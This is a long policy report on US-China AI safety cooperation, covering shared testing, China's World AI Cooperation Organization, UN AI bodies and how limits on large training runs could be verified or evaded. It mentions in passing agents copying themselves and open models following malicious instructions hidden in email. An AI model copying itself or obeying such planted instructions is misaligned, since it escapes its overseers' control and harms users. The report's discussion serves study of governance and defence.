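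There is a Cold War precedent for sharing something more valuable. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing them made sense because both countries were safer if neither launched a weapon by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety method is a good candidate for sharing if it meets the same two conditions. A way to stop agents from copying themselves might qualify, but reinforcement learning from human feedback would not, because it makes models more useful as well as better behaved.

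### Does sharing tests give away too much?

The best objection to sharing evaluation methods is that developers can use them to improve their models. To avoid underestimating a model, a tester needs techniques that bring out everything it can do. One such technique is telling the model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved answers on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise score could help someone build a dangerous model, because it would show whether each change had worked.

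The objection is very strong for biology. A realistic test may have to identify the steps where an amateur would fail, and a list of those steps would help an amateur. Neither government should hand over such a test, and both would be right to be suspicious of a request for one.

The objection is weaker for public benchmarks and for general advice about testing. China already has WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, and American researchers can read the Shanghai laboratory's reports. When Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of sharing best practices for testing before release, he may have meant something closer to a protocol than to a secret test. Without telling anyone how to make a weapon, two governments could agree that developers should test a model before publishing its weights, try to remove its safeguards, involve outside experts and record their settings.

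The governments could also compare their secret tests without exchanging them. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each privately test the same five open models on biology, including some from both countries, and exchange only their rankings of how dangerous the models are. If both ranked the same model as the most dangerous, their tests would probably be measuring something similar. If the model CAISI ranked most dangerous was the one the Shanghai laboratory ranked safest, at least one of the tests would have a serious problem, which they could then look for.

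They would have to keep the rankings confidential, because a list of the models most useful for making biological weapons could help people who want to make them. Agreement on five existing models wouldn't guarantee agreement on a much stronger one. But the comparison would cost little, and both countries could do it with models that anyone can already download.

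## How is China shaping international AI institutions?

China has proposed several international plans for AI since 2023, and in 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials say the UN should remain the main forum for governing AI and that developing countries need help to build and use it. They also mention safety in these plans, but their firmest promises so far concern training and access.

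### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative stated China's own position, so it didn't need other countries' agreement. In it, China declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. China also called for assistance to developing countries to close the gap in both AI and the ability to govern it, in a passage that Cheung and Wang quote.

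In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The resolution passed without a vote and with American support. It is not binding and does not cover military AI.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was much more specific about safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* summarises its 13 proposals, which include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information about threats, emergency response, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was therefore repeating an idea that already had some official backing when he suggested in 2026 that countries recognise each other's test results. But the plan came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, not directly from the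 central government, and no ministry publicly took charge of carrying it out.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

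### What WAICO is so far

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The full list, published by the Russian news site 360.ru, has twelve countries in Asia, ten in Africa, four in Latin America, and Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all large democracies, are among them. The Beijing news site Qianlong reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. None of these 37 countries belongs to the G7 or the EU. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

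The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The standing committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, before any other country did. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it too.

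It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted the agreement and may have confused the two. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was still working to get the organisation running, according to Xinhua.

Neither Xinhua's account of the agreement nor Klerk.ru's mentions membership fees, voting rules or penalties for ignoring a decision. If each country has one vote, the 13 African members on the two lists would hold about a third of the votes. If votes depend on contributions, China could probably control most decisions, since few other members have much money to spend on AI abroad.

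According to Klerk.ru, WAICO is supposed to help countries exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into fields such as medicine. These tasks don't require much power. The Russian site 72news.ru also lists common technical standards, compatibility between AI systems, and open-source software. Standards could give WAICO real influence if members put them into law or government contracts.

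*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three objectives for the organization: wider cooperation under the principles of the UN Charter, better access to AI, and the promotion of "safe, ethical" and trustworthy AI. The third is broad and could cover anything from tests for biological misuse to customer service guidelines. An official notice from Kazakhstan, published by Mail.ru, describes common approaches to governance, standards and safe development "exclusively for civilian purposes", so Russia and Iran can take part without discussing their military uses of AI.

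### How Chinese authors explain the strategy

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team Yao leads at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a fairly full version of the Chinese argument. It begins with inequality, arguing that a few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data and models, and that countries that only supply data and buy finished products will have to accept rules that others write. The report therefore argues that international governance should make AI affordable and useful as well as prevent harm.

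Yao calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" but observes that governments have been emphasizing them less. The evidence includes the Paris and Delhi AI summits, which turned toward innovation and investment, and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. Western governments did make this shift, but an agenda focused on development also suits China, which has cheap models to offer.

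Yao wants the UN at the centre, and China has practical reasons to agree. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and rich countries cannot exclude China from the UN as the founders of the testing institutes' network excluded it from theirs. Yao notes that the leaders of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others) have also backed a central role for the UN and rejected a fragmented system. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that officials presented WAICO in 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, instead describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN. WAICO cites the UN Charter but has its own members and headquarters, so both descriptions fit.

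Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, is more open about what China could gain. He argues that countries receiving strong open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

If a health ministry builds its records system around a Chinese model, its programmers will learn the model's tools, its suppliers will buy chips that run the model well, and its next contract will require compatible software. After a few years, changing suppliers would be expensive. This kind of technical dependence may be starting in Malaysia. Yao reports that the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs AI systems on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and that the country's national AI platform uses Z.ai models adapted by local developers.

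Using Chinese models doesn't necessarily lead countries or companies to adopt Chinese governance norms. The American coding company Cursor built a product on Kimi without adopting any Chinese rules, and Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen while the country remained in the Western-led testing network. Zhang's prediction is probably more accurate for countries that have no AI rules yet and few experts to write them. Yao's team, however, says cooperation should avoid creating new technological dependence, which is what would make Zhang's method work.

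### The comparison with the infrastructure bank

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016. In both cases, China offered developing countries something they lacked and built an international institution around it before the United States proposed an alternative. The bank attracted members beyond China's usual partners, including Britain, Germany and France, which joined despite American objections. It has also funded projects jointly with the World Bank.

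WAICO lacks comparable support from rich countries and has less to offer its members. Cheung and Wang point out that loans take a long time to arrange, whereas China has already made its models available. They treat this as an advantage for Beijing, but it also gives governments less reason to join WAICO. Countries have to deal with the bank to get a loan, but they don't need to be members of WAICO to download Qwen.

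The bank also started with $100 billion in capital, while Xi's most specific promise at WAICO's launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. If these were split evenly among only the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 places a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator but wouldn't change a country's position in AI.

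China's proposed export controls could make WAICO membership more valuable. If Beijing restricts exports of its best models' weights, it could make licences easier for WAICO members to get. WAICO would then be more like the bank, because members would get something that outsiders couldn't simply download.

### The UN's bodies and the American refusal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies of its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments can discuss that evidence. Delegates discussed the panel's preliminary findings at the first dialogue, which took place in Geneva in July 2026, the same month WAICO's founders signed their agreement.

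In its summary, the panel commits to assessing evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, a broader scope than that of the *International AI Safety Report*. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can order a company to do anything.

China supported both bodies in its 2025 Action Plan, while the United States opposes global AI rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump rejected global regulation again when he met Xi in November 2026, although his administration has accepted direct talks with China.

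A UN limit that the United States didn't join would miss most of the world's frontier models. American opposition also lets Beijing defend global rules without saying which ones it would impose on DeepSeek or Alibaba, because nobody is close to agreeing on any. China's support for the UN would be better evidence of its intentions if it proposed a rule that constrained Chinese companies, such as shared testing before they publish a strong model.

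### Safety practice for countries that have none

One prediction is that WAICO will bring safety work to countries that don't do any. A hospital group in Zambia that wants to use an open model, for example, needs to know whether the model leaks patient records or follows malicious instructions hidden in an email, and most countries have few people who can check. Concordia AI reports that in November 2025 the World Internet Conference's experts complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border tests of frontier models. They wanted the UN to organise wider testing, with shared tools and an early-warning system. WAICO could do some of this sooner than the UN because it has fewer members to persuade.

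So far China has offered more help with using AI than with testing it. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that, besides the training places, Xi promised centres for applying AI in cooperation with BRICS, the African Union and two Asian groups. In the remarks Xinhua published on 9 November, Guo mentioned practical cooperation, capacity building and sharing the benefits of AI, but not safety tests.

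The safety practices China teaches also matter. A regulator who learned only the tests required to register a public chatbot could approve a model without checking whether it helps people make weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could offer a much more useful course, since it already tests models for biological misuse and deception. Even 50 of the 5,000 training places would give several small countries their first trained testers.

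### Two blocs with different rules

A second prediction is that WAICO will divide the world into groups with separate rules. Trivium China sees WAICO as Beijing's attempt to offer developing countries an alternative to Western-led bodies, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) says China wants it to counterbalance American influence over AI norms. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure.

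The membership lists only partly support this prediction. Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the Western-led testing network. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 but also belongs to BRICS, through which China is offering its new AI centres. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

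Governments have good reasons to join both American and Chinese AI initiatives, because each side offers something the other can't yet replace. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that analysts divide power over AI into four layers: chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models, and influence over standards. The United States leads in much of this, but China can offer cheap finished models and a seat in a forum where members discuss standards.

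Depending on American or Chinese AI is also risky. Foreign customers lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of an American order, and China's draft export controls suggest that Beijing might restrict access too. Some governments are trying to build more of their own AI as well. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI over four years, and India is assembling data in more than 22 of its languages.

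Members give mostly practical reasons for joining WAICO. Kazakhstan's notice mentions exchanging good practice and reducing its technological gap. Dmitry Grigorenko, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for AI, hopes to sell Russian technology abroad, which will put Russia in competition with Chinese companies.

Countries can belong to both groups as long as the two don't make conflicting demands. That could change if WAICO adopted technical standards that conflicted with ISO's, or if Washington made access to American chips depend on leaving WAICO. For now, WAICO is too new to have a body of rules that could force countries to choose.

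### Surveillance and censorship

Critics also fear that China will spread its methods of political control. WAICO can't have done much of this yet, so the evidence comes from earlier Chinese exports. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries. But American companies supplied it to 32, and a police force that buys Chinese cameras doesn't necessarily adopt Chinese rules for using them.

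Laws are better evidence of adopted norms. Freedom House, an American group that promotes democracy, reported in 2018 that Vietnam had introduced a cybersecurity law closely resembling China's after its officials received Chinese training. Vietnam's ruling party already censored the internet and may have wanted such a law anyway. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025, by contrast, sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does, which suggests that a government can borrow from China on one subject and from Europe on another.

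Models can also spread censorship without any government deciding to adopt it. In China Media Project's test, models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave evasive answers about Uyghur cultural programmes. Malaysia, a mostly Muslim country, uses models from both companies. A student there who asks about Uyghur culture might get similarly evasive answers unless local developers have trained the model not to give them. Developers can do this because they have the weights, but they first have to notice the problem and decide to fix it.

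This is probably the most direct way for Chinese political norms to reach other countries through AI, and it doesn't depend on WAICO. Researchers could find out how common it is by asking the original models and the versions that foreign governments have adapted the same political questions.

### Will WAICO last?

Trivium China doubts that WAICO will gain much support. It calls China's record with technology governance bodies "patchy at best" and says many Chinese-led platforms have ended up abandoned, but it doesn't name any.

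WAICO grew quickly at first and then slowed. It went from 29 signatories to at least 37 in about two weeks, but it had 38 in November, so at most one more country joined in the following three months. Governments may have hurried to sign before a deadline for founding members, or most interested governments may have already joined.

Because WAICO is based on a treaty, it is harder to abandon than an informal platform. Xi has also called its creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", so officials would find it embarrassing to let it fail soon. But an organisation can last a long time without much influence. The World Internet Conference has met since 2014 with the support of China's main internet regulator, and its experts write serious reports on AI risks, but it can't make companies or governments follow them. WAICO could easily develop in the same way, holding regular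 meetings and training courses without setting binding safety rules for its members.

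## Could a binding agreement be verified?

How hard an agreement would be to verify depends on what it limits. China and the United States could probably learn to verify a limit on very large training runs within a few years, if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres. They are much further from being able to verify a limit on automated AI research.

### What an inspector would have to see

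- **Very large training runs:** A rule could cap the number of calculations that go into one model. An inspector would need to know where the advanced chips are and confirm that no group of them had done enough work on a single model to exceed the cap.
- **Automated AI research:** A rule could limit how much research AI agents do on their own successors. An inspector would have to see what the agents were working on, because an agent that writes code for a customer uses the same chips in much the same way.
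- **Release of dangerous models:** A rule could forbid the release of models that fail a safety test. An inspector would need the test result and proof that the tested model was the one the company released. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can repeat the test, but by then nobody can undo the release.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and checking that the country has no undeclared computing. The second task is harder to finish, because failing to find a secret data centre doesn't prove that none exists.

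### How the methods work

Much of this research goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. His system for checking training runs has four steps:

1. The governments keep a register of advanced chips, starting at the factory.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. This is a short code that would change if the weights changed.
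3. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the owner to match the fingerprints to a transcript. They then repeat a small part of the training to see whether it produces the next saved version.

Random checks can work because a large training run uses many chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 3.2% chance of finding one used in the run. If the inspector picks 100, the chance of finding at least one is about 96%. But the method fails if the register of chips is incomplete or the owner can falsify the chips' logs.

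Later work has added other methods, which differ a lot in how much access they need:

| Method | What it can show | Cost and intrusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips | Needs chipmakers' help, but little access to data centres | Partly possible now |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Cheap, and needs no permission | Works now for large sites |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Needs help from utilities | Works now for large sites |
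| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has | Needs many staff and full access | Possible now |
| Recording devices | What the chips have been doing | New equipment inside data centres | Still in development |
| Checks on training logs | Whether a declared run is genuine | A computer cluster that both sides trust | Still in development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of secret violation | Cheap, but risky for the people involved | Possible now, with uncertain results |

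A chip register is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Finding chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

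Inspectors could start visiting data centres right away. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

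Some checks need less access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The method is new but not invasive. An inspector could also direct a live video tour of a data centre, which is less invasive than a visit.

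Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Recording devices are meant to solve this. A network tap copies the data that chips send to each other, sensors measure properties such as power use, and inspectors compare the results with what the owner declared. Baker and colleagues say some versions could be added to existing chips, but all of them still have unsolved technical problems.

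Each country would also suspect the other of tampering with the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The record can help show whether the owner's account of the work is true, but someone still has to decide whether the agreement allowed it.

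Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues say its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run at a large company might involve hundreds of engineers. A military project could involve fewer, and reporting it to a foreign inspector would probably count as espionage in either country.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if these methods aren't good enough, a country could switch off its chips as a last resort and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. This would be convincing but very expensive, because the chips would no longer earn money from customers.

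### Could either country hide a large run?

Suppose China and the United States banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the level at which China's draft export controls would require a licence. A chip similar to Nvidia's H100 might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A 90-day run at the threshold would therefore need about 32,000 chips.

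Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would use about 32 MW. DeepSeek's founder has said that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip. He may have meant an Nvidia chip other than the H100, but at that ratio the run would need about 129,000 Huawei chips. The table assumes that each of them uses 50% to 100% as much power as an H100.

| Chips | Length of run | Number of chips | Power |
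|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or similar | 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| Huawei | 90 days | 129,000 | 64–129 MW |
| Nvidia H100 or similar | One year | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| Huawei | One year | 32,000 | 16–32 MW |

Satellites would probably find a site for either of the 90-day runs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. The large sites stand out because they need a lot of cooling equipment for the size of their buildings. But this was a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The Huawei site would be easier to find than the Nvidia one because it would need more power for the same work.

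A government that spread the run over a year would need only 8,000 H100s and 8 MW, which is below the level that satellites reliably detect. China would have trouble hiding the run this way with Huawei chips, because it would need at least 16 MW even over a year.

The simplest way to cheat is to use a known data centre. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and satellite images can't show whether one is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A company could do a banned training run at a declared site and say that the chips were running a chatbot. Only inspectors with recording devices or reliable logs would have a good chance of detecting the run.

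### What a limit on training would miss

A country could also split the run between several sites. Four data centres with 8,000 H100s each would use 8 MW apiece, and satellites could miss all four. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to make this easier, so they would rather track chips than look for buildings. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to send text to customers, but not to train efficiently across several groups.

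Progress in algorithms is a harder problem. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A 90-day run would then need only 4,000 H100s. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide. At 10²⁴ operations, the strictest of the caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, a run would need about 320 chips and a third of a megawatt, and the site would be hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building.

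A cap on a model's initial training can also miss improvements made afterwards. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's improvement in hacking came entirely from further training. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review has a separate cap for this stage. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. This is hard to monitor because generating those attempts looks a lot like serving customers.

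*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or making a company prove that at least 95% of its computing went to approved work. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around such measures, unless AI sped up their research. The measures would give governments time to build better checks, but they wouldn't be a permanent solution.

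Limits on automated research share these problems and are even harder to verify, because a small secret data centre could discover a better algorithm and someone could then carry it to another site on a memory stick. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes examining training data for banned methods, for example by looking for AI-written text, but inspectors can only check chips they know about. Companies could at least begin by reporting more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants frontier companies to publish how far they have automated their own research.

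### Is this like nuclear arms control?

The comparison with nuclear agreements works best for finding and counting physical things. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of missile data. Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors can count chips much as they counted missiles. A chip register would also resemble the nuclear material accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries aren't diverting the material to weapons.

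The comparison with nuclear inspections fails once inspectors need to know what a chip has been used for. Nuclear work leaves physical traces, which the IAEA looks for by taking samples, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has run a chatbot. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

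Limits on AI would also cost more than limits on nuclear weapons, because a company has good commercial reasons to own 32,000 AI chips, while warheads have no commercial use. Destroying a model is also harder to verify than destroying a missile, because a company can delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

### Why China and the United States would find it hard

Inspectors could act as spies, because if they can see enough to confirm what a company is training, they may also see how to copy it. The three US agencies that condemned Chinese distillation in September said the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An American official who believes this won't want Chinese engineers in OpenAI's data centres. Chinese officials have similar fears about American tampering.

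Cryptography could help because, as Lawfare explains, it lets a country run an agreed program on its secret data and prove that the result is genuine without revealing the data. For instance, the country could keep a model's weights secret while proving that the model passed a biology test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says some Nvidia chips can already do this on a limited scale for less sensitive work, but the most sensitive work would need large investments in security. China would also be relying on an American company's chips for the proof.

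China is unlikely to accept a freeze while it is behind. A cap at the level Chinese companies have reached would let American companies keep stronger models that China could never match. A higher cap would let Chinese companies catch up while the leading American ones stood still, which Washington would object to. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind.

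China has traditionally refused to negotiate on nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi didn't repeat this condition in his statement before the three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November, according to the Arms Control Association, but he didn't offer any limits either.

A register based on TSMC's records would also leave out Huawei chips made in China, so Beijing would have to open Chinese factories to inspection. This gap will grow as China uses more of its own chips. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee says that Chinese security officials want China to rely on American chips only in the short term.

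The American government has shown little interest in opening up. According to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng xử lý 'các sự cố AI'*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, Trump said on 26 September that he would rather not work more closely with China on AI because the United States was far ahead, and a country in the lead doesn't share. American data centres also belong to private companies, and some of them handle government secrets.

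Neither China nor the United States gives even its own independent inspectors a legal right to monitor training continuously. The analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a lab. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside American companies would create such a role, though so far only by voluntary agreement. Governments that get used to inspecting their own labs may find it easier to accept foreign inspectors.

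### When would an agreement last?

An agreement is more likely to last if cheating is a bad bet. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if the other side catches it, and the chance of getting caught is p. Cheating then pays on average if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

The agreement deters cheating only if the probability of detection, p, is greater than G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is four times the loss, the rate has to be above 80%. For a government that thinks the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, the gain is so large that almost no inspection system would be good enough.

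The governments can change all three numbers. Using several independent verification methods, as Baker and colleagues recommend, raises the chance of detection. Agreeing in advance on a response, such as suspending chip sales, raises the loss from being caught. An agreed response matters because verification detects violations but doesn't enforce anything, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. A low enough cap reduces the gain from cheating, because a country that slightly exceeds it still won't have a decisive advantage. But a lower cap is also harder to check.

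Detection also has to be quick. If inspectors come every six months and a training run takes 90 days, the model could be in use before they find the evidence. The agreement would also need a procedure for false alarms, regular reviews of the cap, and rules for chips that Chinese or American companies use in other countries, since a company could otherwise do a banned run in Malaysia.

### Are unverified steps worth more for now?

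China and the United States can cooperate without inspectors on precautions that are self-enforcing, meaning that each country has a reason to take them whatever the other does. China benefits from finding flaws in its hospitals' software even if the United States does nothing, and neither government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon.

Kimmel asked former American negotiators and people involved in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics for the official dialogue. The negotiators thought only two topics had a better than even chance of leading to productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The people in the unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic, perhaps because they have never had to get two governments to approve an agreement. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely soon.

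The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) also argues against a package deal, and says each side mainly needs to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. By Concordia AI's count, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the previous year. If the other five published safety results for their open models, foreign laboratories could repeat the tests without an inspection agreement.

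Critics of this approach can point to earlier promises that failed. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on each side's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge. The promise on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after Shenzhen has a similar weakness. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a crisis phone line failed during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, when the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart and the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

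A stronger objection is that self-enforcing steps don't cover the hardest case, in which safety requires a company to give up part of its lead. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for shared warning signs and brakes that the two countries can enforce without trusting each other. This would do more about loss of control than exchanging test results, because it could require a lab to stop before building a dangerous model. But enforcing the brakes would require the checks that neither government is ready to accept.

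Delaying work on verification is also risky. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. In the meantime, the computing needed for dangerous abilities falls. If governments begin this work only after a serious accident, they may be willing to sign an agreement but have no good way to check it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more hopeful estimate that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

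Researchers from both countries could start work on verification without an agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how to develop methods that both countries would trust. Researchers could begin with a few hundred chips in a third country such as Singapore, using only public models and data. Chinese engineers would try to hide a training run from the Americans, and then the two teams would switch roles. If either team succeeded in hiding a run, both countries would learn about the weakness before they had to rely on the verification equipment.
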